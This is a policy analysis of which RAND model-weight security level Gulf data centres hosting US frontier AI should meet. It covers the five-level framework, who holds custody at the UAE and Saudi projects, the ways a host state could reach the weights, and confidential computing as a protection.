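# What level of model-weight security should Gulf data centres that host US frontier AI have to meet?

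## What do the five security levels measure?

US companies are building large artificial intelligence (AI) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the governments control the land, the borders and much of the workforce. Some of these sites may run frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Critics and supporters of the projects disagree about how well the sites must protect the models from theft. The usual scale for this protection has five levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report published by RAND, a non-profit US research organisation. Many people in the dispute never name a level, so matching their demands to one requires care about what each level means.

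### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold the model's abilities. Producing them takes computing power, data and much engineering skill. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures date from 2024, and newer models have since cost more. The finished weights take up a few terabytes and fit on a single commercial hard drive.

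Rebuilding such a model from nothing takes all of those inputs, but someone who has copied the file needs only enough computing power for inference (running the finished model to answer requests) and knowledge of the architecture (the structure the numbers fit into). Nevo and colleagues note that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. They put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three-quarters of a word. At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

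*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, says that a stolen weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen research technique is little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, except as something to sell.

The loss is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies of a stolen weight file or cancel them as a company can cancel a stolen password. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, added that whoever holds the file can strip out the developer's safety training, and that the developer no longer decides who uses the model or for what. Nevo and colleagues cite press reports of leaked models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and they consider at least one of the two an irreversible leak of a model that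 was then at the frontier. Once a model is public, guarding any particular copy of it has no value.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not terabytes of weights. Most uses of a model also do not require reading the weights directly, so a company can restrict access to them through a narrow interface.

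### From attacks to attackers

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government national security posts, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. From the interviews and published literature, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps, an armed break-in and a military takeover. The great majority have a real-world precedent. A few were included because several experts described attacks that never became public, and some of the AI-specific ones because the majority view was that the technique was new but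 likely to work.

The experts then helped to score each vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). A score of 1 means that a single operation by that class of attacker, using that vector, has at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 5 means the chance is above 80 per cent. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker would need to do more to get them out.

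RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible, and placed the defence against each vector in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so defences against it belong at SL3. An armed break-in scores 1 up to OC3, then 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, so the heavier guarding against it belongs at SL4. RAND then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, mainly to add overlapping layers of defence.

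Each class is defined by the people, time, money and prior access behind one operation. Its name is only an illustration, so the definition takes precedence where the two conflict.

| Attacker class | What one operation can draw on | Matching level | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login; a log of who opened the weights |
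| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; outside penetration tests |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3 | Interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two-person approval of sensitive code |
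| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4 | Hardware caps on outgoing data; confidential computing; no phones or laptops near the machines |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5 | A completely isolated network; nobody alone with the system; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence |

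Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL4 is the first to add confidential computing, which uses chip features to keep data encrypted and isolated from whoever runs the machine.

People who quote the levels tend to leave out the hedges in their definitions. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" by OC4 attackers. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, saying that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". No level is a guarantee. Nevo and colleagues point out that their scores describe a single operation and that the chance of at least one success rises with each further attempt. For example, a defence that stops 95 per cent of operations would have about a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in twenty independent attempts.

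The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run operations in two of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that they prioritise most. A data centre at SL4 would probably withstand most of such a state's routine operations, but the same state could breach it if its leaders committed a thousand people and a billion dollars to stealing these particular weights. Calling a site "secure against China", or against any other named country, is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much that country would spend on this one target.

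Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe their version of the framework as conditional: it estimates the protection an organisation would probably need for a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. They leave the choice of asset and adversary to others. The 2024 team did the same, although AI companies were already writing voluntary policies that tied security to a model's capabilities.

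Each security level is defined by an outcome, namely that a certain class of attacker probably fails. Its benchmark lists the measures that RAND's experts thought were the minimum for that outcome. Nevo and colleagues say that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that in most cases weakness to a single attack vector can undo an organisation's security. Extra spending on software does not make up for a gap in physical security. A company that has implemented every SL4 measure has good evidence that it is near SL4, but it still has to test whether an OC4 team would get in.

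### The steps to SL4 and SL5

SL3 is already demanding for a commercial company. Under RAND's benchmark, the weights are stored in a small number of central locations, on machines that the company doesn't share with any other organisation. At most 20 people can make copies. The company keeps two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely, and a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of its staff, whichever is larger. SL3 also covers attacks by insiders, which SL2 leaves out even though they are among the biggest risks at that level. But much of the protection is still software.

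At SL4 the attacker is usually a state. It may have many zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the vendor) and tools years ahead of public knowledge. RAND therefore moves the critical protections out of software and general-purpose hardware and into specialised hardware. For example, at SL3 a company can limit outgoing data by letting researchers run their own code on a server that releases data only slowly. At SL4 the limit applies to every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and the company enforces it physically, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests limiting outgoing data to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but calls for more research on the figure.

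At that rate, stealing a full copy would take twenty years, but a thief may not need one. A compressed version that keeps only four bits of each number still performs decently, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises companies to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. If a company bases the limit on their full size instead, a thief could have a usable copy in two years.

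The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, provided it meets three conditions. The key that unlocks the weights must exist only inside the protected part of the chip, the code that runs there must be able to release only the model's answers, and the protection must withstand someone with physical access to the machine. In 2024, the versions available for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, did not meet the third condition.

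Other SL4 requirements are relevant to who owns and runs the building. RAND suspected that a cloud provider's standard service could not meet SL4, though a more tailored one might. Third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected machines. The company needs four independent layers of defence and about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking. All of this reduces productivity, and the experts argued most about the measures that reduce it most.

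SL5 restricts what the company can do with the model. RAND gives two options for storing the weights. One is an air-gapped network (one with no connection to outside networks), from which no more than 50 gigabytes in total can leave each month, after review by several people. The other is a new kind of sealed device that holds the weights and answers requests, but cannot output the weights under any command. It would resemble the hardware modules that guard the most sensitive encryption keys. RAND expected companies to need these devices for any model in commercial use, but knew of no existing example.

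Similar rules apply to people and buildings. Armed guards protect the site at all times, staff inspect every device in the isolated network about once a week, and a colleague watches even authorised employees as they work. Protection must match what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. For the building, RAND refers to the technical specifications under ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on building and managing SCIFs (secure rooms or buildings for handling such secrets), but does not require formal accreditation. Hardware comes from the company itself or from suppliers vetted by highly reliable sources, such as the national security community. There are eight independent layers of defence. If repairing an outage would mean connecting an outside device to the isolated network, the service stays down.

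RAND wrote in 2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Several of the measures did not exist yet. Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could then protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that developing and deploying the missing measures might take about five years. Companies would also probably need help from the national security community. The benchmark suggests this help could include advice on tamper-proof enclosures, lists of trusted suppliers, and counterintelligence support for employees whom a foreign service might threaten.

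A year later, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people called the SL5 Task Force, also drew the line between SL4 and SL5. In her view, only SL5 requires industry and government to build the solution together. Her group aimed to give US laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, but she considered it an open question whether a company could keep running a model for users at that level. Some of the engineering has since advanced. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design that organisations can build today from proven technologies, though it requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are much narrower uses than a general commercial service.

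The experts behind the 2024 scale largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Claims about SL5 are therefore much less settled than claims about SL2.

### What the scale leaves out

The five levels measure protection against theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. RAND left out integrity (nobody has tampered with the model) and availability (the service keeps running), so a site could meet SL4 in full and still lose power or run a model that a saboteur has altered. Some measures, such as regularly comparing the running software with a clean master copy, also help detect tampering, but RAND chose them to prevent theft. Military takeover is on the list of attacks because soldiers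 inside a data centre can take the weights, but bombing the data centre would not count.

RAND also wrote the measures for AI companies to carry out themselves, and did not cover what governments could add. The benchmarks include deployments in which another organisation runs the model on its own premises, but meeting them from SL3 upwards requires considerable control over the site, such as choosing the guards, searching for hidden devices and deciding who may enter. A company that rents space in a partner's building has to secure those powers by contract, and then depends on the partner to honour the contract and on the local courts to enforce it.

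The feasibility scores also deserve some caution, because they are rough averages of expert opinion and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical access, supply chains and human spies. Nevo and colleagues add that the scores may well be too low, because victims and governments never disclose most advanced attacks by states.

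That uncertainty applies to the attacks that separate SL4 and SL5 from the levels below. In the table of scores, nine vectors get a 1 for all three weaker classes and a higher score for OC4 or OC5. (RAND gives the number as eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary.) Four of the nine are physical: slipping past access controls, breaking into protected hardware, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Two more work through people, by planting a job candidate or pressuring the organisation as a whole.

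Most of the analysis of state attackers also assumes a foreign government that works in secret and from outside the country. Nevo and colleagues warn that organisations will have "a significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil, but they do not estimate how much harder. OC4 and OC5 include legal cover and the interception of communications, but RAND defined no separate class for an attacker that also governs the territory where the data centre is located.

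## What is being built in the Gulf, and who would hold the weights?

A host state's chances of stealing the weights depend largely on custody, meaning who controls the machines, keys and staff that give access to the weights. The companies have published a good deal about power capacity and chips, but much less about custody.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, on 10 square miles. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus, and several US companies are helping to operate it. The department said the computing power was reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and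 approved cloud providers. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president.

The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The launch statement on the UAE president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), sets out the partners' roles. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies networking and network security. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, is a partner without a stated task. The developer is Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The investment firms MGX and Silver Lake hold minority stakes in Khazna, according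 to Data Center Dynamics.

Two buildings make up the first 200 megawatts. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025), which also reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the site. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that both buildings were complete, a little later than promised. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026), published the same day, reported only that the main construction stages were complete.

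Neither report establishes that the chips in the finished building are working. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, projected 200 megawatts in operation by December 2026 and the full gigawatt by about January 2028. Its latest satellite image dated from November 2025, so these are forecasts based on how fast similar buildings went up. The remaining 4 gigawatts are less certain. G42 was discussing them with other US cloud companies in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Since the Iranian strikes of 2026, officials have been planning to spread much of that capacity across the country.

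Published chip counts are easy to misread. Gulf Today (2025) reported that the phase opening in 2026 would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips, while Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives about the same number for the whole gigawatt. The number fits the smaller phase better, because 200 megawatts would give each chip 2 kilowatts, about what a GB300 needs with its share of the surrounding equipment, while a gigawatt would give each chip 10. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings will have the equivalent of 253,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip) and cost $7.6 billion, and that the full gigawatt will have about 2 million H100 equivalents and cost $37.9 billion.

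Microsoft's operation in the UAE is older and smaller. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An H100 does roughly three times the work of the older A100, so the two together come to about a tenth of what Epoch AI expects in Stargate's first two buildings. Microsoft is also adding 200 megawatts of data centre capacity through Khazna, the first of which is due to start up at the end of 2026, according to the companies' joint announcement on Zawya.

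### Humain's projects in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi plans centre on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Chavez describes two deals that Humain announced in May 2025. In one, Humain and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, are investing more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" that AWS will operate. In the other, Nvidia is to supply chips for a network of "AI factories" that Humain will operate, beginning with 18,000 GB300s for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that first delivery would use about 36 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the cluster's planned power.

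More partners have joined since. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, listed the deals that Humain announced around the 2026 LEAP technology conference:

- a 250-megawatt data centre with Together AI, a US company that rents out computing power for AI
- a 50-megawatt AI zone with Amazon
- a joint project with the chipmaker AMD and Cisco for 1 gigawatt by 2030

Humain also announced at the conference that its AI infrastructure was operational, though the Washington Institute's account does not include a figure for the capacity in service. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in total. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and maintained that construction was on schedule. Most of this capacity is still only planned, and the UAE is well ahead in finished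 buildings.

### Who controls which part

The table draws mainly on Chavez's comparison of the deals in October 2025, with Epoch AI's later judgement on who owns the Stargate chips.

| Project | Land and building | Chips | Operator of the machines | Guards and technicians | Encryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE provides the land; G42 owns the building | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Employer not disclosed; G42 runs the facility | Not disclosed |
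| Microsoft's cloud in G42 buildings | G42 owns the building; landowner not disclosed | Microsoft, which imported them under its own licences | Microsoft | Employer not disclosed; G42 runs the facility | Not disclosed |
| AWS–Humain AI Zone | Not disclosed | AWS, which is to use its own servers | AWS | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia–Humain AI factories | Landowner not disclosed; Humain runs the facilities | Humain | Humain | Not disclosed; probably Humain or its contractors | Not disclosed |

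Although Stargate UAE is described as "operated by OpenAI and Oracle", Chavez expects the US companies to run the models, software and cloud services, while the Emirati side owns and operates the facility. If so, the people who maintain the power and cooling, and probably those who control the doors, work for Khazna or its contractors. OpenAI's engineers could administer every server remotely and still have no say over who enters the server halls. Microsoft has disclosed a little more about its staffing. It has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers, but it has not said who guards the server halls or how many of its staff may enter them.

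The last column matters most for the weights. A developer can send them to the Gulf in encrypted form, and a copy of the encrypted file is useless without the key. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the key must exist only inside the protected part of the chip, so whoever decides which chips receive the key controls the weights. OpenAI could keep that decision in the United States. Its servers there would release the key only after attestation, in which a chip sends signed proof of what it is and what software it is running. G42 could then own the building and the chips without holding the key. None of the four projects has disclosed whether it works this way. According to Chavez, Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design that would isolate the chips and weights physically and in software.

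Chip ownership is a separate issue from the keys. The owner of a server normally decides who repairs it, when to replace it and where the old parts go. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle need contract terms that take those rights away. Epoch AI lists G42's ownership only as likely, and notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy the chips.

### Three custody arrangements

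A US company that runs its own machines in its own building has the control over the site that RAND's benchmarks require from SL3 upwards, though the host state still controls the land, power supply, police and visas. This arrangement is the closest to a data centre in the United States, but it is hard to confirm where it exists in the Gulf. Microsoft refers to "our datacenters across the country" and expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centres in the UAE by the end of 2025. Amazon also has data centres there. But spending on a data centre can go into equipment for a leased hall, and neither company's public statements make clear who owns each building.

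In both Stargate UAE and Microsoft's partnership with G42, a US company operates inside a host-owned building and depends on a contract for everything it can't do through software. Microsoft and G42's contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, commits both companies to US standards for cybersecurity and physical security. According to Chavez, a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and disputes go to arbitration in London. The companies have not released the text. Chavez interprets it as covering only the environments that Microsoft operates, and he found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE as of October 2025. Microsoft's position is also stronger because it appears to own the chips.

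In the remaining arrangement, the host's own company runs a US developer's model on machines that it administers. Humain's AI factories already work this way, except that the model is not a US developer's. Saudi officials have described them as a sovereign asset for training national models, and Humain's own Arabic model, ALLAM, poses no risk to American weights. If a US developer sent closed weights (ones it does not release) to Humain, the host's staff would have both administrative and physical access to the machines holding them, and the developer would have to rely almost entirely on the chips' own protections. RAND's SL4 benchmark bars third parties from the protected machines, which is hard to reconcile with a third party administering them. Humain's partners include Google and SpaceXAI, which both develop frontier models, so such a transfer is a practical possibility.

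Different companies can be in charge of different machines on a single campus. Chavez cites reports of a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, 100,000 for systems that G42 operates and 400,000 for US companies. The two groups of machines could be in neighbouring buildings of the same design.

### Which weights are already there

Closed American weights are already running in the UAE. The best evidence is OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page for business and university customers. OpenAI offers them "inference residency" in the United States, Europe and the UAE. If they choose the UAE, graphics processors in the country run all inference on their content. A processor can't run a model without loading its weights, so OpenAI must have placed working copies there.

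The list of models has grown quickly. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that the service offered only GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, when it began in 2026. OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.5 and one of the GPT-5.6 models in late October, and the whole GPT-5.6 family by late November. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these closed weights are recent but not at the very frontier. However, the delay between a model's release and its arrival in the UAE has been shrinking.

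OpenAI does not disclose whose building or chips it uses for this service. Customers were using it at least six weeks before Khazna announced that Stargate's first two buildings were complete, so the service may have started in an existing cloud region, perhaps Microsoft's, or in an early section of the new campus. Without that detail, nobody outside the companies can tell which custody arrangement protects the GPT-5.6 weights today.

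Cloud catalogues are weaker evidence, because a customer in Dubai can use a model that runs in another country. In mid-2026 Microsoft listed OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4 for its UAE North region, but under a "global" option in which any Microsoft region that has the model may process the request. For standard deployments that stay within the region, it listed only a speech transcription model and three models that convert text into numbers for searching. However, according to a November 2025 reply on Microsoft's support forum, inference stays local for customers who reserve capacity in UAE North. If that is correct, some OpenAI weights were in the UAE months before OpenAI launched its own service there.

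The evidence is thinner for Anthropic's Claude models. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its UAE processors to provide access to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. That could also describe an application that runs in the UAE and calls a Claude model hosted elsewhere. Amazon offers Claude to customers in the UAE and Bahrain through a service that can send each request to a different region, according to Basudan's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models*. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* explains that the possible destinations depend on the profile the customer selects and the region the request comes from. An entry in Amazon's Gulf catalogue therefore does not show that Claude's weights are in the Gulf. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has promised that Stargate UAE will connect every Emirati government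 agency to the world's most advanced models. This is a plan for the new cluster and does not show which weights Oracle's existing cloud regions hold.

These company documents contain no comparable evidence for Saudi Arabia. OpenAI does not list the country among its regions for inference, or even for storing customers' data. Humain has announced that its infrastructure is operational, but that does not show that a closed US model runs on it.

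OpenAI has confirmed only inference in the UAE, and the public plans for Stargate UAE also suggest inference. The launch statement promises "low latency inferencing", and the Commerce Department emphasised fast service to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes making OpenAI's tools available to government, hospitals and schools. None of these statements rules out training, and a gigawatt of GB300s could be used for it. In Saudi Arabia, training is an explicit purpose. Chavez describes Amazon's AI Zone as designed for large-scale training and fine-tuning as well as for running finished models.

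Whether a cluster trains models or only runs them affects how many copies of the weights need protecting and how many people have access to the machines. A cluster that only runs a finished model needs complete copies of it in memory, but can keep them in a fixed, narrow system that few people change. Training a model there would mean repeatedly saving its full weights to storage and giving researchers much wider access to the machines. Fine-tuning a closed US model in the Gulf would also require its weights to be there, even if the developer did all the original training in the United States.

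## What could a host state do with physical access?

The UAE and Saudi governments would already be inside the country, unlike the foreign attackers that RAND mostly considered. Border checks, police patrols and work permits make a break-in riskier for a foreign spy, but the host government controls all three. RAND's feasibility scores also account for whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. A score for an intelligence service operating abroad can therefore understate what the same service could do at home.

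RAND considers an armed break-in risky because police may arrest the intruders and trace them to their sponsor. If the sponsor is the host state, its own police could carry out the entry. Such an attacker could compromise a data centre without defeating its network security, however good that security is.

### Points of access

A host state could have sensors hidden in a data centre before any servers arrive. A US tenant can search a finished hall for hidden devices, as SL3 requires, but it can't easily look inside concrete, ducts and wiring that someone else's contractors installed. At the Abu Dhabi campus, those contractors work for Khazna. A hidden sensor could capture the key that decrypts the weights instead of the weights themselves. According to RAND, many experts think a full set of weights is too large to leak through stray electrical or acoustic signals. A decryption key is tiny,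 though, and researchers have recovered keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, lists shielding against such signals among the requirements that companies must plan years ahead, because they can't add them to a building at short notice.

Servers, spare parts and replacement drives pass through the host state's customs. Customs officers can hold a shipment for inspection, whereas another country's intelligence service would have to find and divert it before altering it. Officers can also hold the laptops of visiting engineers. RAND notes that states often get into travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security check, and cites news reports that someone was believed to have copied the US commerce secretary's laptop during a trip to China in 2007.

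Once the site is running, technicians visit regularly to maintain the cooling, power and fire systems. RAND treats any service with access to a sensitive room as a possible route of attack, even if the work doesn't involve the sensitive machine. This route is hard for foreign attackers to use. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers behind Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant. A host state could ask the maintenance company to send a technician the state trusts. Maintenance staff may also take away old drives, which are an easy source of data if nobody has wiped or destroyed them.

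The host state also controls or licenses the companies that supply power and fibre. Tapping the fibre should yield only encrypted traffic, so cutting the power might be more useful to an attacker. RAND describes attackers who disrupt a critical service, hoping that staff will bypass a defence in their hurry to restore it, for instance by connecting a debugging device to an isolated network. Isolation is hard to maintain even without such pressure. One expert told RAND that unintended connections to the outside occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for them.

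A host state can put pressure on local employees that a foreign intelligence service would struggle to match. RAND's examples of leverage include jail and threats to relatives, and both are easier for the government of the country where the employee's family lives. A Gulf government can also cancel a foreign worker's residence permit. Background checks probably help less than they would in the United States, because the host state keeps many of the records they rely on. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting is enough for SL5 anywhere, and suggest that companies may need their government's help with vetting.

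Finally, the host state can issue legal orders. A court or ministry could order the building's owner to admit inspectors, or order a US company's local subsidiary to hand over data and keep quiet about it. RAND lists access approved by an organisation's own leaders as a separate attack vector, and gives the US example of Carnivore, which the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court permission. But an order only works on people and property within the state's reach. An Emirati judge can make staff in Abu Dhabi open a door, but can't get the decryption key from them if they have no means of releasing it.

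### Secret theft and open compulsion

A host state could use most of these routes secretly or openly. Secrecy has a large advantage because a US company that doesn't know about the theft will keep sending new models and chips. The state might then steal each new version as it arrives. To stay hidden, the state has to avoid damaging equipment, setting off alarms or leaving an obvious gap in the logs. Cameras, tamper-evident seals, surprise inspections and rules against working alone make this harder, provided that the people who check them answer to the US company.

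A state could openly compel access by sending police or soldiers, or by serving an order that the company can't refuse. RAND cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. It considers a military takeover fairly easy for a state, but expects it to have severe consequences for that state and probably provoke serious retaliation. The main restraint on open compulsion is therefore political. In the Gulf, retaliation could include an end to deliveries of chips and models.

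Alarms and logs do little against soldiers who enter openly. If the developer learns of the entry in time, it can stop releasing keys from abroad and shut down the machines. The state can then keep the hardware for years and damage any of it while looking for a way in. An access order with a gag clause falls between covert access and open seizure, because local managers would know about the access but the head office in California might not.

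### Where the UAE and Saudi Arabia fall on RAND's scale

RAND rates operations rather than governments, but documented cases show roughly what each government has been able and willing to do.

The best-documented Saudi case took place at Twitter in San Francisco. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, from November 2019, describes how Saudi officials and a go-between allegedly recruited two employees between November 2014 and May 2015 to look up private information about users. The employees had legitimate logins, and prosecutors said Saudi agents obtained data on known critics of the kingdom and thousands of other users.

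A jury convicted one of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*, a Saudi official gave him a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000 through a bank account in Lebanon. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling left in place his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, as Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reported. The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, has only been accused. According to the 2019 complaint, he left the United States the day after Twitter confronted him, and prosecutors believed he was in Saudi Arabia.

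The known gifts and payments to Abouammo come to $242,000, well within the $1 million that an OC3 operation can spend, and recruiting insiders is typical of OC3. States can also give the people involved a safe refuge, which most criminal groups can't. So the operation was at least OC3, with some state backing. Saudi officials needed a go-between, a meeting in London and a Lebanese bank account to reach an employee in California, but they could approach a technician in Riyadh directly.

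The main example involving the UAE is Project Raven. Reuters reported in January 2019 that more than a dozen former US intelligence staff had worked in this Emirati hacking unit, which spied on other governments, militants and human rights activists. The unit used a foreign vendor's tool that could break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. In September 2021 three Americans agreed to pay more than $1.68 million to resolve US criminal charges over their hacking work for the UAE.

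A standing unit with government backing and access to unknown software flaws fits OC4 better than OC3, although the reported number of American specialists is closer to OC3's ten people than to OC4's hundred. The UAE had bought much of this capability from abroad, which makes it no less dangerous but means the country's rating depends partly on whom it can hire.

Both cases are several years old and concern surveillance of people, which is easier than stealing weights from a well-defended data centre. There may also be cases that never became public. RAND's definition of OC4 includes "many intelligence agencies across the world", so a reasonable working assumption is that both countries have OC4 capability, though the evidence is better for the UAE. Neither case comes close to demonstrating OC5 capability.

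Control of the site doesn't help a government find flaws in software, but it greatly raises that rating for attacks that work through buildings, suppliers and staff. The host state already has the kind of access these attacks need, which OC5 attackers may take decades to build up. A host state with OC4 skills may therefore be as dangerous in these attacks as an OC5 attacker from abroad. A site that meets SL4 could then have adequate software security but inadequate protection against physical, supplier and insider attacks.

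The host state might still lack the expertise to extract data from protected chips. RAND considers this difficult and expects only large organisations that regularly attack hardware to be good at it. A stronger state, such as China, could provide the specialists, while the host provided the machines, the time and an innocent reason for being near them. Together they could reach OC5 even if the host could not do so alone. Such a partnership with a Gulf government is hypothetical, but intelligence services have worked together in similar ways before. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades.

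The stronger state might not need the host's consent either. It could bribe or hack one of the local contractors, so the host's control over the site would protect the weights only as well as the host guarded against bribery and hacking.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption is the usual answer to an untrusted building. How much it helps depends on what the weights are doing at the time.

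| Where the weights are | Usual protection | What someone with physical access gets |
|---|---|---|
| At rest, on a drive | Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere | A file that is useless without the key |
| In transit, on a cable | Encryption between the two machines | Traffic that is useless without the key |
| In use, in a processor's memory | Confidential computing | Depends on the chip and the attacker's skill |

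A graphics processor can't run a model on weights encrypted in the ordinary way, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere inside the building. RAND warns that encryption alone therefore doesn't stop an attacker with physical access, who may be able to plant something that captures the key the next time a legitimate user needs it.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The protected area inside the chip is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB300. For a developer that keeps its keys in the United States, the process would be roughly as follows:

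1. The server's main processor creates a sealed virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has.
2. The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode, and the chips encrypt the connections between them.
3. For attestation, the chips produce their signed reports, with signatures that lead back to the manufacturers.
4. The developer's server in the United States checks the signatures and compares the software with the version it has approved.
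5. If everything matches, the developer's server sends the key. The sealed machine decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

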